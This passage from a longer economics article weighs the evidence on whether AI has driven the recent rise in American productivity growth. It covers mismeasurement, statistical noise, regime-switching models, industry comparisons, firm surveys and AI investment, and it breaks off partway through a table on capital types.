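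Another test is whether measured productivity recovers first in the firms and industries that adopted a technology first. If early adopters' measured productivity stayed weak long after they had finished reorganizing, and later adopters did no better or worse than firms without the technology, that would be evidence against a hidden gain. So would a fall in the value investors place on these firms' intangible capital. A fair test requires forecasting the size and date of the recovery before the figures are published.

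### What AI adds

Free AI assistants raise the same problem as free search engines. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans a consumer surplus of about $97 billion in 2024, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. They assumed 82 million users and used a survey in which users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. GDP isn't meant to include this surplus. If it did, and the whole surplus appeared in the two years after ChatGPT's release, growth would have been less than 0.2 percentage points a year higher. The surplus is probably larger now because AI has improved and spread, but it would add to growth only while it kept increasing.

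A free assistant can also replace something people used to buy. Someone who uses one to translate a letter instead of paying a translator $50 lowers GDP by $50 but still gets the translation. Measured productivity doesn't necessarily fall, because the translator's hours also drop out of the figures unless the translator does other work.

The statistics may also miss falling prices. If a subscription to an AI assistant stays at $20 a month while the assistant becomes much more capable, a price index that does not adjust for the improvement will show no fall in price. This error cannot be larger than AI's direct contribution to growth, which is small as long as consumers spend little on AI, however fast its price falls.

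Mismeasuring the price of most AI that businesses buy distorts GDP even less, because that AI is an input to other products. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts. If statisticians overstate the AI's price, they understate the AI company's productivity and overstate the law firm's, but the two errors cancel out in GDP unless the AI is imported or exported. Statisticians can still miss improvements in the contracts themselves, as they could before AI.

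The statistics could miss much more output in the form of intangible investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson suggested that the assets firms build around AI might be worth ten times their measured investment in it. That investment was about 0.1 percent of American GDP in 2017, which would put the missing output at about 1 percent. Goldin and colleagues call the tenfold ratio extremely high. Even at that ratio, measured growth would be a full percentage point too low only if all the unmeasured investment began in a single year. AI investment has since become much larger, but the same ratio cannot simply be applied to it. If measured investment reached 1 percent of GDP, a tenfold ratio would mean that firms were devoting another 10 percent of GDP to reorganizing around AI.

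## How long it takes to recognise a new trend

Output per hour in American nonfarm business has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent over the previous twelve years. Even without measurement error, this would not prove that the trend has risen, because productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that several years of fast growth can occur by chance.

### Telling 1.5 percent from 2.5 percent

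Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, put the standard deviation of annualized quarterly productivity growth at nearly 4 percentage points between 1947 and 2006. This means that growth in a typical quarter was roughly 4 points above or below the average. Growth has varied less recently, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points over the ten quarters to the third quarter of 2026, but it still swings widely. Output per hour shrank at a 1.8 percent rate in early 2025 and grew at a 5.2 percent rate two quarters later, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Nonfarm Business Sector* page on FRED.

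If each quarter's deviation from the trend is independent of the others, an average becomes more precise with the square root of the number of quarters:

**95 percent margin = 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of quarters)**

Three years contain 12 quarters, so with a quarterly standard deviation of 4 points, the three-year average falls within 1.96 × 4 ÷ √12, or 2.3 points, of the true trend in 19 cases out of 20. An average of 2.5 percent would then be compatible with any trend from 0.2 to 4.8 percent.

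To tell a trend of 2.5 percent from one of 1.5 percent, an economist needs a margin of error of 1 point or less. If the true trend is 2.5 percent, a margin of 1 point gives only a 50 percent chance of ruling out 1.5 percent, because half the time the measured average will fall below 2.5 percent and 1.5 percent will still lie within the margin. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about twice as long.

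| | Standard deviation of 4 | Standard deviation of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on a three-year average, points | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Years for an even chance of telling 2.5 from 1.5 percent | 15 | 4 |
| Years for an 80 percent chance | 31 | 9 |

The right-hand column is too optimistic, since it relies on ten quarters without a recession. The left-hand column may be too pessimistic, because some quarterly errors cancel out. If statisticians overstate output in one quarter, they tend to understate growth in the next. With a standard deviation of 4, the margin on the average since 2019 is 1.5 points, nearly twice the pickup of 0.8 points.

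*It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, includes a check that does not depend on the formula. It compares average growth over past periods with growth over the following five years. Forecasts based on the previous three years missed by an average of 0.96 percentage points. The formula implies an average miss of about 1.2 points, assuming a constant trend and a standard deviation of 4, so it somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty. Forecasts based on longer periods were only slightly more accurate, missing by 0.87 points with ten years of data and 0.88 with 20, perhaps because a long average includes years when the trend was different.

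### Revised figures and hindsight

The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to 4.9 percent, almost entirely because it raised output growth by 1.2 points. Adding 1.3 points to one quarter's annual rate adds about 0.3 points to growth over four quarters, so growth over the past year rose from the 2.1 percent reported in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

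A similar surge a year earlier did not last. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The 4.9% mystery* that growth in the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9 percent, and that analysts were searching for an explanation. By August 2026 the estimate for that quarter had risen to 5.2 percent, but growth averaged about 1.3 percent over the next three quarters.

Revisions have usually raised measured productivity growth. Dylan Jacobs and Pawel Krolikowski examined averages over 25 quarters in the Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026). The median revision was an increase of 0.26 percentage points, and only about a tenth of first estimates were later revised down. For first estimates between 1.5 and 3 percent, the median increase was 0.18 points. Revisions are therefore unlikely to erase the recent pickup. It may be slightly larger than it looks, because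 the older figures used for comparison have already been revised many times. But some past increases came from changes in definitions and methods, and future changes may not raise measured growth.

Even a fully revised figure for a given year leaves most of the uncertainty about that year's trend in productivity growth. In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) used successive editions of the American figures to measure how this uncertainty falls as data arrive. Adding the year's own figure and all its later revisions still left about two thirds of the uncertainty that remained after earlier years' data for output per hour, and over three quarters for TFP. About a dozen more years of data cut it to roughly a quarter for output per hour and a third for TFP.

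They measured uncertainty as a variance, the square of the standard deviation. The margin of error therefore shrinks less than these fractions suggest, and after a dozen years it is still at least half its original width. Early estimates also tended to show changes in trend a few years late, and sometimes showed false changes around recessions. After about five years, the estimates usually changed little.

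A change of method can alter the estimated trend years later. The US Congressional Budget Office first put trend TFP growth for 2010 at 1.2 percent, later cut the estimate to 0.6 percent, and in 2021 raised it to about 3 percent. The official figure for actual TFP growth that year stayed near 3 percent throughout. According to Goto and colleagues, the office had changed its view of how far the economy was from full capacity.

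### Models that look for high-growth periods

Economists at the Federal Reserve try to separate trend from noise with regime-switching models. These treat history as a series of long periods, or regimes, of fast or slow average growth. Andrew Foerster and Christian Matthes published one such model in 2022. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Assume that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth regime. Growth in any quarter is the regime's average plus noise.
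2. Assume that the economy usually stays in its current regime but has a small chance of switching each quarter.
3. Use the historical data to estimate the two averages, the size of the noise and the chances of switching. Nobody has to specify the dates of the regimes in advance.
4. For each new quarter, start from the previous probability of high growth and allow for a possible switch. Then raise the probability if the new figure is more likely under high growth, or lower it if the figure is more likely under low growth.
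5. Go back over earlier quarters and revise their probabilities in the light of what happened later.

Quarterly productivity growth is noisy, so each new figure only slightly changes the estimated probability that the economy is in a high-growth regime. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) estimates average growth at 1.3 percent in the low-growth regime and 3.0 percent in the high-growth regime. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and the probability of the high regime is 40 percent. Growth of 3.6 percent in one quarter is about 1.17 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one, so the probability rises to 44 percent. If statisticians then revise growth to 4.9 percent, the ratio becomes 1.34 and the probability rises to 47 percent. Ignoring the chance of a switch between regimes, growth of exactly 3 percent in every quarter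 would take about seven years to raise the probability from 40 to 90 percent.

Hamza Abdelrahman and Foerster updated the Foerster–Matthes model for the San Francisco Fed in May 2026. Using labour productivity data, they estimated a 57 percent probability of high growth at the end of 2025. The estimate was only 21 percent when they used utilization-adjusted TFP, which made continued slow growth more likely. Adjusted TFP then fell in the first half of 2026, which would probably lower the second estimate further.

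They also tested how the model would have judged the 1990s boom while it was happening. With all the data through 2025, the model clearly places the economy in a high-growth regime by the late 1990s. With data only through 1997, the probabilities were rising but far from conclusive, and labour productivity gave a more optimistic result than TFP, as it does today. Even this test makes the boom look clearer than it would have at the time, because it uses figures revised after 1997.

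Abdelrahman and Foerster see the resemblance to the 1990s as a reason for cautious optimism. It is a weak reason, because they compare the present with the start of a boom that did happen. Judging how reliable a rising probability is also requires counting the times it rose and no boom followed. A similar model has produced several false alarms, mostly around major economic turning points such as the recession of 2007–09.

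James Kahn and Robert Rich, who developed that model, concluded that productivity data alone could not identify a change of regime. They therefore look for a trend that output per hour shares with real pay per hour and real consumer spending per hour worked. Pay should rise with productivity in the long run, and spending should also follow productivity as people become richer. The three series have different short-term swings, so a change that appears in all of them is more likely to be a change in trend. Kahn and Rich also use hours worked to help remove the effect of the business cycle.

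In August 2024 Kahn and Rich's model still indicated low growth, despite strong productivity figures in 2023. By November it gave a 41 percent probability of high growth, mainly because statisticians had revised data going back to 2018. The revisions raised estimated annual growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for consumption and 0.35 for pay. Kahn and Rich, writing with Alexander Cline, suggest that the changes to consumption and pay may have mattered more than the change to productivity. Adding series such as consumption and pay therefore reduces one source of noise but exposes the model to more revisions.

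Kahn and Rich updated the model again in January 2026. In *The AI Moment?*, Mary Daly (2026), president of the San Francisco Fed, cites the update as consistent with the view that earlier AI applications, such as machine learning, had not produced sustained gains in productivity growth. The San Francisco Fed's own model gave mixed readings for the end of 2025.

The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* report gives a more optimistic estimate of 2.5 percent for trend growth in output per hour in early 2026, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. But that estimate came soon after two very strong quarters in 2025, and estimates for the latest quarters are the most likely to change. The San Francisco Fed's probabilities are more informative because they show the uncertainty as well as the central estimate.

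### How economists recognized past changes

Policymakers have made damaging mistakes because they recognized a change in trend late. Economists took years to recognize the slowdown that began in 1973, and many now believe that the Federal Reserve kept interest rates too low in the 1970s because it overestimated how fast the economy could grow.

The boom of the 1990s was hard to see for the opposite reason. Daly recounts that the figures published in 1995 and 1996 did not show faster growth in output per hour, although revised data later showed that growth had begun to accelerate before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers because they did not fit the surge of investment in computers. He looked instead at particular industries. Retailers were using inventory software to cut their stocks, and trucking companies were using satellite positioning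 to reduce empty trips. The Fed held off raising interest rates, and strong growth followed.

Greenspan's success shows that evidence from firms can reveal a change before aggregate data do, but not that such evidence is usually right. Companies can give examples of useful new technology in almost any year, even when productivity is growing slowly.

Many economists remained doubtful well into the boom. In 2000 Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle and argued that much of the rest was confined to the information technology industry. That March, when the boom was already about half over, Solow said that computers were now visible in the productivity statistics, 13 years after joking that they were not.

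To test whether their model would have done better, Kahn and Rich ran it on the data available each August. Its estimated probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 was almost as high as the estimate made with hindsight. They date the change to 1997, so the model would have taken about two years to recognise it. However, they designed the model after the boom, when they knew what it needed to detect, so the slowdown that began around 2005 was a fairer test.

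The model's record on that slowdown is mixed. It began to show signs of slower growth in mid-2005, when pay growth appeared weak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upwards, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the trend remained strong, although the slowdown had begun nearly two years earlier. Their later work found that the model would have detected it by August 2007. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) used the latest data to place the return of slow growth in 2004.

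If a lasting change began in 2023, this record suggests that a good model might already show it, but that later estimates could still reverse that result. Economists might need until about 2028 to be reasonably confident, since trend estimates usually settle after about five years. They would also need evidence from TFP, because heavy investment can raise output per hour without faster technological progress.

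### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that productivity growth in private nonfarm business will average "over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and speed up discovery. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win.

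Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Counting ten full years from the end of 2019, growth of 1.8 percent a year would raise output per hour by 19.5 percent. Growth of 2.3 percent a year over the first 27 quarters has already raised it by 16.6 percent. The remaining calculation is:

1.195 ÷ 1.166 = 1.025, or 2.5 percent over 13 quarters

Gordon therefore wins only if growth averages less than about 0.8 percent a year from now on. Because the Bureau rounds its 2.3 percent figure, the threshold could be between about 0.7 and 0.9 percent. The bet could also be read as measuring growth from the level reached in the first quarter of 2020. Under that reading, the threshold would be about 0.6 percent if output per hour did not change in that quarter.

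Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* page gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning, but only 14 took part. The sampling calculation gives him better odds. Even if the trend has fallen back to 1.5 percent, growth over the next 13 quarters would be below 0.8 percent, as Gordon needs, only about 10 to 25 percent of the time, depending on the standard deviation used. If the trend is 2.5 percent, Gordon's chance is at most 6 percent.

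A win for Brynjolfsson would therefore be only weak evidence that the trend is now high, since he is likely to win whether or not it is, while a win for Gordon would be stronger evidence that the trend is low. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, but cautioned that several more periods of sustained growth were needed to confirm a long-term trend (Fortune, 2026). The Bureau's figure for private nonfarm business in 2025 is 2.2 percent.

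## Has AI caused the rise in American productivity growth since 2023?

AI has probably added something to American productivity growth, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause of the recent rise. Growth in output per hour picked up in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Industries that use AI heavily have not clearly improved more than the rest. Most companies in a large survey published in early 2026 reported that AI had not yet affected their productivity.

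### Where the extra growth came from

Li breaks growth in business output per hour into its sources. The table's first row is in percent a year and the others are in percentage points.

| | 2005–22 | 2023 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Investment and utilization | About 0.7 | 1.3 | About 0.6 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
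| Remainder | About 0.3 | 0.5 | About 0.2 |

The remainder is mostly a more skilled workforce, plus rounding. On these figures, better technology supplied only about a fifth of the pickup.

That fifth depends heavily on two bad quarters. The San Francisco Fed's series shows utilization-adjusted TFP shrinking at an annual rate of more than 2 percent in both the first and second quarters of 2026. Leaving them out changes the result:

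- Growth in adjusted TFP from early 2023 to mid-2026: 0.7 × 3.25 years = 2.3 percent in total
- Change during the first half of 2026: −1.1 percent
- Growth up to the end of 2025: 3.4 percent over 2.75 years, or about 1.2 percent a year

By the same calculation, output per hour grew about 2.8 percent a year up to the end of 2025. That is 1.3 percentage points faster than in 2005–22, and TFP would account for about half of the difference. Single quarters of this series are unreliable, so TFP's true share could be between a fifth and a half, or outside that range.

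Utilization shows the opposite pattern, rising about 1.5 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026 while adjusted TFP fell 0.42 percent. Spread over the whole period since early 2023, that rise averages nearly 0.5 points a year, which may be all that utilization contributed. Rising utilization is a poor basis for lasting growth because staff and machines can only work so hard.

### Why the official TFP figures look better

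The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts TFP growth in private nonfarm business at 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. The average is 1.3 percent, nearly twice the San Francisco Fed's figure of 0.7 percent.

Most of the gap arises because the two series end at different dates. The official figures stop at the end of 2025, and up to then the San Francisco Fed's adjusted series had grown almost as fast. The official figures also include changes in utilization, which the San Francisco Fed removes, so the two series would probably have moved further apart in early 2026 even if both had covered those months. Two smaller differences are that the official series leaves out farms and, as Klein points out, that the San Francisco Fed uses a different concept of business output from the Bureau's.

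Both sources show TFP growth weakening after 2024, even as more companies adopted AI. If AI were the main cause of the rise, one would expect TFP growth to have strengthened. AI's effect on measured productivity could be delayed, since firms may first be building intangible capital that the statistics leave out, but that would also mean AI did not raise the measured figures in 2023 and 2024.

### The case for AI

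In a Financial Times article in February 2026, Brynjolfsson made the best-known case that AI has caused the rise (described in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its estimate of American jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Employers had added 1.46 million in 2024. Output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so each hour of work must have produced more. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, almost double the average of the previous decade. He concluded that the country was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase".

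Attributing the faster productivity growth to AI is the weak part of this argument, because any cause that let firms produce more with few extra workers would look the same in these data. Productivity growth also slowed in 2025, the year when the gains from AI were supposed to start appearing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in private nonfarm business grew 2.2 percent that year, down from 3.0 percent in 2024.

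The jobs figures may be misleading. Each year the government corrects its monthly survey of employers against unemployment insurance records, and the cut to the 2025 figure came from such a correction. The Productivity Institute explains that many businesses count unauthorized immigrants in their answers to the monthly survey but leave them out of insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. If these people are still working, the corrected figures understate hours and overstate productivity.

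Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics relied on narrower evidence. Output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 although employment there fell. Brown accepted that these companies had earlier cut staff because they overhired during the pandemic, but argued that continued cuts during a boom implied a large contribution from AI. Software fits this account well. Programmers were among the first people to use AI for much of their work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that output per hour at software publishers rose 12.9 percent in 2025, after rising 4.0 percent in 2024. But software publishing is a small part of the economy. If an industry produces 2 percent of output and its productivity growth rises by 9 percentage points, aggregate productivity growth rises by only about 0.18 points.

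Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looked at the same economy as Brynjolfsson but saw no sign of AI in figures for employment, productivity or inflation. He also found none in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

A different kind of estimate starts from workers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans about how much time generative AI saved them in the past week. In late 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their working hours on average, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. About a quarter of workers were users, so the saving across the whole workforce was:

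0.26 × 5.4 = 1.4 percent of all hours

Using data from August 2025, the three economists estimated that AI might have raised output per hour by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared. That is almost 0.5 percentage points a year over slightly less than three years, or nearly half of the increase in productivity growth compared with 2005–22.

This is closer to a ceiling than a central estimate, because it assumes that people turn the time they save into output. It also relies on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, which vary widely. Fortune (2026) cites a London School of Economics study in which AI users in certain professions could save a workday a week, nearly four times the American average. Time savings that became output would appear mainly as TFP growth. A gain of 0.5 points a year exceeds the whole rise in adjusted TFP growth up to mid-2026, though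 not the larger rise up to the end of 2025.

### Did firms just shed spare workers?

AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration, which Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, dates to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Since then output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Syverson notes that Americans were starting more businesses and changing jobs more often during the pandemic, which fits the starting date better. A New York Times article from July 2026, quoted in the forum post *Improving labor productivity*, lists tight labour markets, digitization and remote work among the causes. AI could still have made a growing contribution later, and Syverson considers that more plausible the longer the fast growth lasts.

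Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a more specific alternative in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, a practice economists call labour hoarding, because they expected demand to rebound sooner than it did. Since 2022 those firms have been letting their payrolls shrink relative to their sales, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

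Suppose a firm employs 104 people to do the work of 100. If it sheds the four spare workers over three years, output per worker rises by 4 percent, or about 1.3 percent a year. After that, the firm has no spare workers left to shed, so the extra growth stops, although the firm remains more productive than it was.

To test this, Luck compared industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus labour through 2021 later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. When Luck put surplus labour into the same statistical model as each of six measures of AI exposure, surplus labour still predicted which industries slowed their hiring, and none of the AI measures did.

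This is good evidence that unusual staffing in 2021 affected later hiring, but weaker evidence about productivity. The result concerns hours, and an industry can cut hours because its sales are falling, without raising output per hour. Some of the pattern may also have arisen without any hoarding of workers. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, or if the industry had an unusually busy year, its hours would tend to grow slowly afterwards anyway.

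If firms had mainly been shedding unwanted staff, unemployment should also have risen. Li reports that it has stayed close to its July 2026 level of 4.1 percent since late 2024, even though job growth has been falling, and infers that the demand for workers and the supply of workers slowed together. Part of the slowdown in hours must therefore reflect a shortage of new workers.

Luck's account also depends on the years used for comparison. CSIS compares the recent period with 2013–19, when employers were still rehiring after the Great Recession, and finds that the growth of labour input slowed by 1.3 percentage points while output growth hardly changed. In the official averages over whole business cycles, labour input growth barely changed, from 1.1 percent a year in 2007–19 to 1.0 percent in 2019–25, while output growth rose from 2.1 to 2.7 percent. Neither baseline is neutral, because 2013–19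 starts in the middle of a recovery and 2007–19 includes a deep recession.

Luck's comparison with the 1990s is more persuasive. During the internet boom of 1995–2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose along with it. Hours worked kept growing even in the quieter years from 1987 to 1995, when offices were filling with personal computers. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity jumped because firms cut labour faster than output. Luck thinks the present looks more like those recoveries. Still, hours have been flat rather than falling, with a decline of 0.1 percent in 2024 and a rise of 0.4 percent in 2025 in the official series.

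### How capital growth can slow while capital deepening rises

Luck reports that capital input has been growing more slowly, while the San Francisco Fed finds that investment has boosted productivity. Both can be right, because investment raises productivity through capital deepening, which is growth in capital per hour worked rather than in total capital.

Capital per hour worked can grow faster even when firms add capital more slowly, if growth in hours slows more. If capital grows 3.0 percent a year and hours grow 1.5 percent, capital per hour grows 1.5 percent. If capital growth then slows to 2.7 percent and hours growth to 0.2 percent, capital per hour grows 2.5 percent.

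The official figures resemble this example. Capital input grew 3.0 percent in 2019 but 2.7 percent a year in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Capital per hour nevertheless grew 2.7 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.8 percent in 2007–19. Growth accounting therefore attributes to investment some productivity growth that results from slow growth in hours, and this portion would shrink if hiring recovered.

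### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

If AI were driving the rise, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use AI most. Four economists have looked for this pattern, using study designs that differ enough to affect the results.

| Economist | Measure of AI use | What is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Six measures of exposure | Change in productivity growth up to 2024 | No relationship |
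| Syverson | Share of firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment | Contribution to growth, 2019–25 against 2007–19 | Positive, but could be chance |
| Li | Census survey of firms | Contribution to growth, 2024–25 against 2006–19 | Only one of the four heaviest users contributed more |
| Tedeschi | Sectors with high AI adoption | Productivity growth before and after the pandemic | Faster in high-AI sectors, but already so before |

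One of Luck's six measures comes from about two million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so the result does not rest only on guesses about which jobs AI could do. But the industry data end in 2024, and AI has improved and spread a great deal since. Luck accepts that AI may already be having large effects inside firms, and claims only to rule out effects big enough to change the productivity of whole industries by 2024.

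Syverson and Li both measure each sector's contribution to national productivity growth, which is the sector's own productivity growth multiplied by its size. This is the right measure for finding where the national pickup came from, but it is less suited to finding whether AI helps the firms that use it, because a large improvement in a small sector adds little to national growth.

In Syverson's plot, sectors with more AI improved more, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance. This is mainly because of retail, where productivity growth sped up sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and chance becomes a much less likely explanation. Syverson rightly warns against relying on this result. Dropping one inconvenient industry after seeing the results can often produce a pattern. Retail's improvement also helped raise the national figure,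 so it is part of what needs explaining.

Li finds no general tendency for the industries that use AI most to contribute more to productivity growth than they did before the pandemic. These industries are professional services, information, finance and education. The contribution from professional services rose more than that of any other industry, but the other three did not speed up.

Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* reports that Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found faster productivity growth in sectors with high AI adoption. He also found that these sectors already had faster growth before the pandemic, when capable language models were not in wide use. Dynamic, technically skilled industries tend to adopt new tools early. Comparing only current growth rates would therefore mistakenly attribute to AI a lead that these industries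 had held for years. Syverson, Li and Luck avoid this error by comparing each industry with its own past.

Tedeschi attributes the recent gains mainly to heavier use of existing capital, such as factories running longer and hotels filling more rooms. This is consistent with the San Francisco Fed's estimates. He also cites server racks and clusters of AI chips that companies had already paid for, so some of the heavier use comes from demand for AI.

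None of these tests could easily detect a moderate effect. With about 20 sectors, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.44 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and sectors differ for many reasons besides AI. In 2025, changes in output per hour in selected service industries ranged from a 12.9 percent rise at software publishers to a 10.8 percent fall at wired telephone and internet carriers. An AI effect of half a percentage point would be very hard to detect among differences that large. The tests are therefore better evidence against a large AI effect concentrated in the heaviest users than against a small one.

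### The latest industry figures

The newest industry data give little support to a broad AI-led boom. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics release of 20 November 2026 that Targeted News Service summarizes. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21. The small difference in the number of industries listed can't explain the decline.

Wholesale trade led productivity growth in 2025, and retail and agriculture led it in 2024. None of these industries is among the heaviest users of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) shows that output per hour rose 4.4 percent in wholesale trade and 2.9 percent in retail in 2025, as output grew and hours fell in both. Wholesalers and retailers could be using AI to manage stock or answer customers, but firms in other industries report using it more and have had smaller productivity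 gains.

The best industry evidence for AI comes from professional and technical services, which include law, accounting, consulting and computer services. TFP contributed 0.3 percentage points more a year to private business growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and this industry supplied 0.2 points of that increase, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). This agrees with Li's result. But ChatGPT was available for only about two of the five years, and these firms switched to remote work early in the period. The industry figures cannot separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

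### What firms and workers report

AI has raised productivity in some workplaces. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant in stages. By comparing agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, they found that it raised problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best ones became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

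If customer-support agents work 2 percent of all hours, the same gain for all of them would cause a one-time rise of only about 0.3 percent in national output per hour.

Evidence from many occupations is less impressive. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In the 2025 version of their study, workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the records showed no detectable effect on earnings or hours. The records do not measure output, so they cannot show directly whether productivity rose.

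In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms were using AI, but more than 80 percent said it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or slightly less than 0.5 points a year.

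An Atlanta Fed-led survey of executives was more positive. As BMO summarizes it, firms generally reported gains, with the largest in finance, professional services and other highly skilled sectors. Most of the gains came from greater efficiency and innovation rather than extra equipment. But executives perceived larger gains than were measured, possibly because revenue takes time to catch up. The survey also used revenue to measure efficiency, and a firm can raise revenue by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to national output.

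The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements on earnings calls, even though AI's effects are not clear in aggregate data.

### Why faster tasks need not mean more output

A large gain on one task shrinks as it passes through a worker's week and then through the workforce. Suppose AI cuts the time for a certain kind of work by 30 percent, this work takes up a fifth of the week in the jobs that involve it, and a quarter of all workers use AI for it:

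0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1.5 percent of all hours

If adoption takes three years, this can add at most half a point a year to growth. The gain will be smaller if workers use the spare minutes to take longer breaks or to polish work that was already good enough. A programmer may finish a change in an hour instead of a day, but if a colleague still takes a week to review it, customers get it only slightly sooner. To turn the time saved into more output, the company has to speed up the review as well, or give the programmer other useful work.

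Some of the gains also cancel out between firms. If opposing law firms in a case both use AI to write longer and better arguments, each lawyer gets more done, but the court still settles one case.

These reasons explain how AI can be useful to millions of people while adding little to measured growth. They do not show that it has added little, because the same arithmetic gives a much larger number once AI can do most of a job and firms have reorganized around it. Ma reports that Brynjolfsson has found "a small cohort of power users" who automate whole processes and finish weeks of work in hours. If such users remain rare, even gains that large will barely raise average productivity nationwide.

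### AI investment and GDP

AI can raise GDP through spending on data centres even if nobody becomes more productive by using it. *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly on AI and the Economy* describes investment as coming first and raising demand for goods, services and workers, which can push up inflation. Any gain in productivity comes later. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes a similar order for general-purpose technologies, in which better and cheaper technology leads to investment and adoption, which then raise aggregate productivity.

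Spending on AI is large enough to affect national figures. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for about 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of GDP growth. The 92 percent figure overstates AI's contribution because it includes equipment and software unrelated to AI and does not subtract imports.

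GDP counts only what a country produces, so imports have to come off. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on chips and servers from abroad, the accounts record:

- Investment: +$10 billion
- Imports: −$6 billion
- GDP: +$4 billion

The remaining $4 billion pays for things such as construction, electrical work and American-made equipment. This spending raises output per hour only if the people doing the work produce more per hour than the average worker. The fund manager GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) argues that AI investment raises measured productivity because it adds a lot of output but needs little labour. For example, if it adds 1 percent to output and only half a percent to hours, output per hour rises by about half a percent. But that gain comes from a change in what the country produces, and would disappear if the investment stopped.

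AI also affects demand indirectly. Levanon notes in *Economic Outlook* that hopes for AI have raised share prices, which makes shareholders richer and supports their spending before any full productivity gain appears in GDP. Strong demand encourages firms to use their existing workers and machines more intensively, so optimism about AI may explain part of the recent rise in utilization.

Once a data centre opens, all $10 billion counts as capital, including the imported chips, and adds to capital deepening. If output does not rise enough to match the extra capital, measured TFP falls. This effect is far too small to explain the weak TFP figures of 2026. Growth in capital input rose from 2.9 percent in late 2025 to 3.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. With a capital share of about 0.38, the extra 0.3 percentage points would lower TFP growth by only about 0.1 points.

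Official data on types of capital show that hardware did not account for the stronger capital deepening of 2024. The table, from the Bureau's TFP release, gives contributions to growth in output per hour, in percentage points a year.

| Type of capital | 1990–2000 | 2007–19 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
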